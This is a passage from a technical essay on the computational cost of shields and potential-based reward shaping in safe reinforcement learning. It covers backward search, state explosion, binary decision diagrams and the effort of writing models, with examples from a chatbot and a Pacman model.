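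Storing results reduces the repetition. A single search gives the exact distance for every state on the shortest path it finds, and later searches can reuse those distances. Searching from a dead end takes the most computation, because the program has to check every reachable state before it can return infinity. But all those states are also dead ends, so the program can mark them together.

A backward search can pause and resume without repeating work. The program searches from the goal until it reaches the agent's current state, then saves its place and resumes when the agent enters a state whose distance it hasn't computed. The total work therefore never exceeds that of one full search.

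This saving is limited because the agent visits the start state first, so the program has to number every state closer to the goal than the start before training begins. It can leave only the more distant states for later. The method also requires a list of the transitions into each state. If the model is a program that can only compute forward from a given state, making this list still requires going through the whole game.

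Putting off the work therefore helps most in a huge game with a goal near the start, or with a planning heuristic, which doesn't require searching the whole state space.

### How rules and variables multiply the states

Even a linear-time search is slow if the number of states explodes. One cause is the specification. Suppose every request must get an answer exactly 20 steps later. The formula G(request → X…X answer), with 20 copies of X, fits on one line, but the automaton has to track which of the last 20 steps contained a request. That takes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If the answer may come at any time within 20 steps, and one answer settles all open requests, the automaton only has to track the age of the oldest open request, which takes 21 states.

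Combining rules takes the product of their automata, so two rules of the first kind, for different requests, need up to 2⁴⁰ states. In general, the automaton for a safety formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

The number of states also grows with the number of variables, since each true-or-false variable can double it. Searching all the states that the chatbot's 136 features allow would take more than 10²⁴ years at a billion states per second.

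Planning for potential avoids this because it searches the safety game instead. Each of den Hengst's six rules, as described, requires tracking only one fact, such as whether the customer has verified the profile. Six such facts have at most 64 combinations. This is a strong argument for the method, but it depends on the rules. Six rules about exact delays would require tracking elapsed time, which could produce many more combinations.

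### Searching sets of states

A program may be able to describe whole sets of states even if there are too many states to list. A binary decision diagram does this with a network of yes-or-no questions about the variables. To check whether a state belongs to the set, the program follows the answers until it reaches an end marked "in" or "out". The diagram stays small if many different sequences of answers lead to the same question, because it stores that question only once.

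A second diagram describes all allowed steps. It has two copies of each variable, one for before the step and one for after. The backward search then goes layer by layer:

1. Start with the diagram of the goal states. This is layer 0.
2. Combine it with the diagram of steps to get every state with a step into the current layer.
3. Remove the states in earlier layers. The rest is the next layer, and its number is the distance.
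4. Repeat until a layer is empty.

For worst-case distances, the program keeps only states in which some action leads into the layers found so far, whatever the environment does. The running time depends on the size of the diagrams and the number of layers, and only indirectly on the number of states.

In another example with 136 variables, each step can change one variable from true to false, and the goal is to have them all false. Layer 68 contains every state with 68 true variables, about 6 × 10³⁹ of them, which is too many to store as a list on any computer. The diagram for this layer has only 4,760 questions. All 137 layers together need fewer than 440,000 questions, which fit into about 9 megabytes.

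Real problems can be almost as favourable. Since about 1990, engineers have used such diagrams to check circuit designs with more than 10²⁰ states. But the method can fail in several ways.

A bad order of questions can make the diagram enormous. Suppose 68 of the variables describe what a customer wants, the other 68 describe what a product offers, and the set contains the states where the two match. If each question about a wish is followed by the one about the corresponding feature, 204 questions are enough. If all the wishes come first, the diagram needs about 9 × 10²⁰, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of answers. Programs search for a good order automatically, but for some sets no order keeps the diagram small. The standard example is the middle digit of a product, whose diagram grows exponentially whatever the order.

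There can also be too many layers. If the 136 variables form a binary number that falls by 1 at each step, every layer contains a single state and has a tiny diagram, but there are 2¹³⁶ layers. Even if the first and last layers are small, one in the middle may exhaust the memory, and a designer usually finds this out by running the search.

### What current shields can handle

The review of shields reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. An environment with only 30 independent true-or-false variables already has a billion. The review adds that real applications may need far more states, and that computing shields efficiently for large models is still an open research problem.

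The largest model that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in 2025 was Pacman, with 100,000 states. The other five had between 81 and 900. The researchers don't report how long the shields took to compute, but the state counts allow a rough estimate of the work involved. With five actions per state, one pass of value iteration over the Pacman model evaluates about 500,000 state-action pairs. The agent also trained for 500,000 steps, each of which requires a move in the game and computation by a neural network. Several passes would therefore still take little computation compared with training.

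The Pacman model is this small because it leaves out the coins. Each coin is a true-or-false variable, so including just 20 of them would increase the number of states from 100,000 to about 10¹¹. The shield works without the coins, but a potential for collecting them all would have to include them. The review likewise lists the goal position among the features that a shield's model can omit. The search for safe states can therefore be easy on a task where the search for distances is infeasible, and D in the break-even condition may have to include building a second, larger model.

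Moving obstacles are hard for both. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half the cells in each of their grids, and a shield with absolute guarantees has to keep the agent out of all of them.

### The cost of writing the model

None of these papers reports how many hours people spent on the models. For the chatbot, the total would include formalising the six rules and writing the abstraction and the labelling function.

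Opinions differ on how difficult it is to construct an abstraction. Den Hengst expects abstractions to be small and perhaps easy to write or to learn from data. Alshiekh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing a faithful and precise model, which they call difficult to obtain, and propose coarser abstractions to avoid this. They name the need for a model as their own method's main downside but conclude that "the effort to construct an abstraction is well-spent", although they never measured that effort.

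If a designer spends an eight-hour working day writing such a model, that is 28,800 seconds, enough time for 28.8 million training steps at a millisecond each. The chatbot's entire training had about 300,000 steps, which would take five minutes at that speed, so a designer who wrote the model only to speed up one training run could never recover the time. A robot that takes ten steps per second would take only 288,000 steps in the same day, and the day's work may well be justified if the agent finds its goal a few days earlier.

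Shielding an agent already requires most of this work, so computing the potential adds little more than specifying the goal and running the search. If the goal depends on variables that the shield ignores, someone has to model those too.
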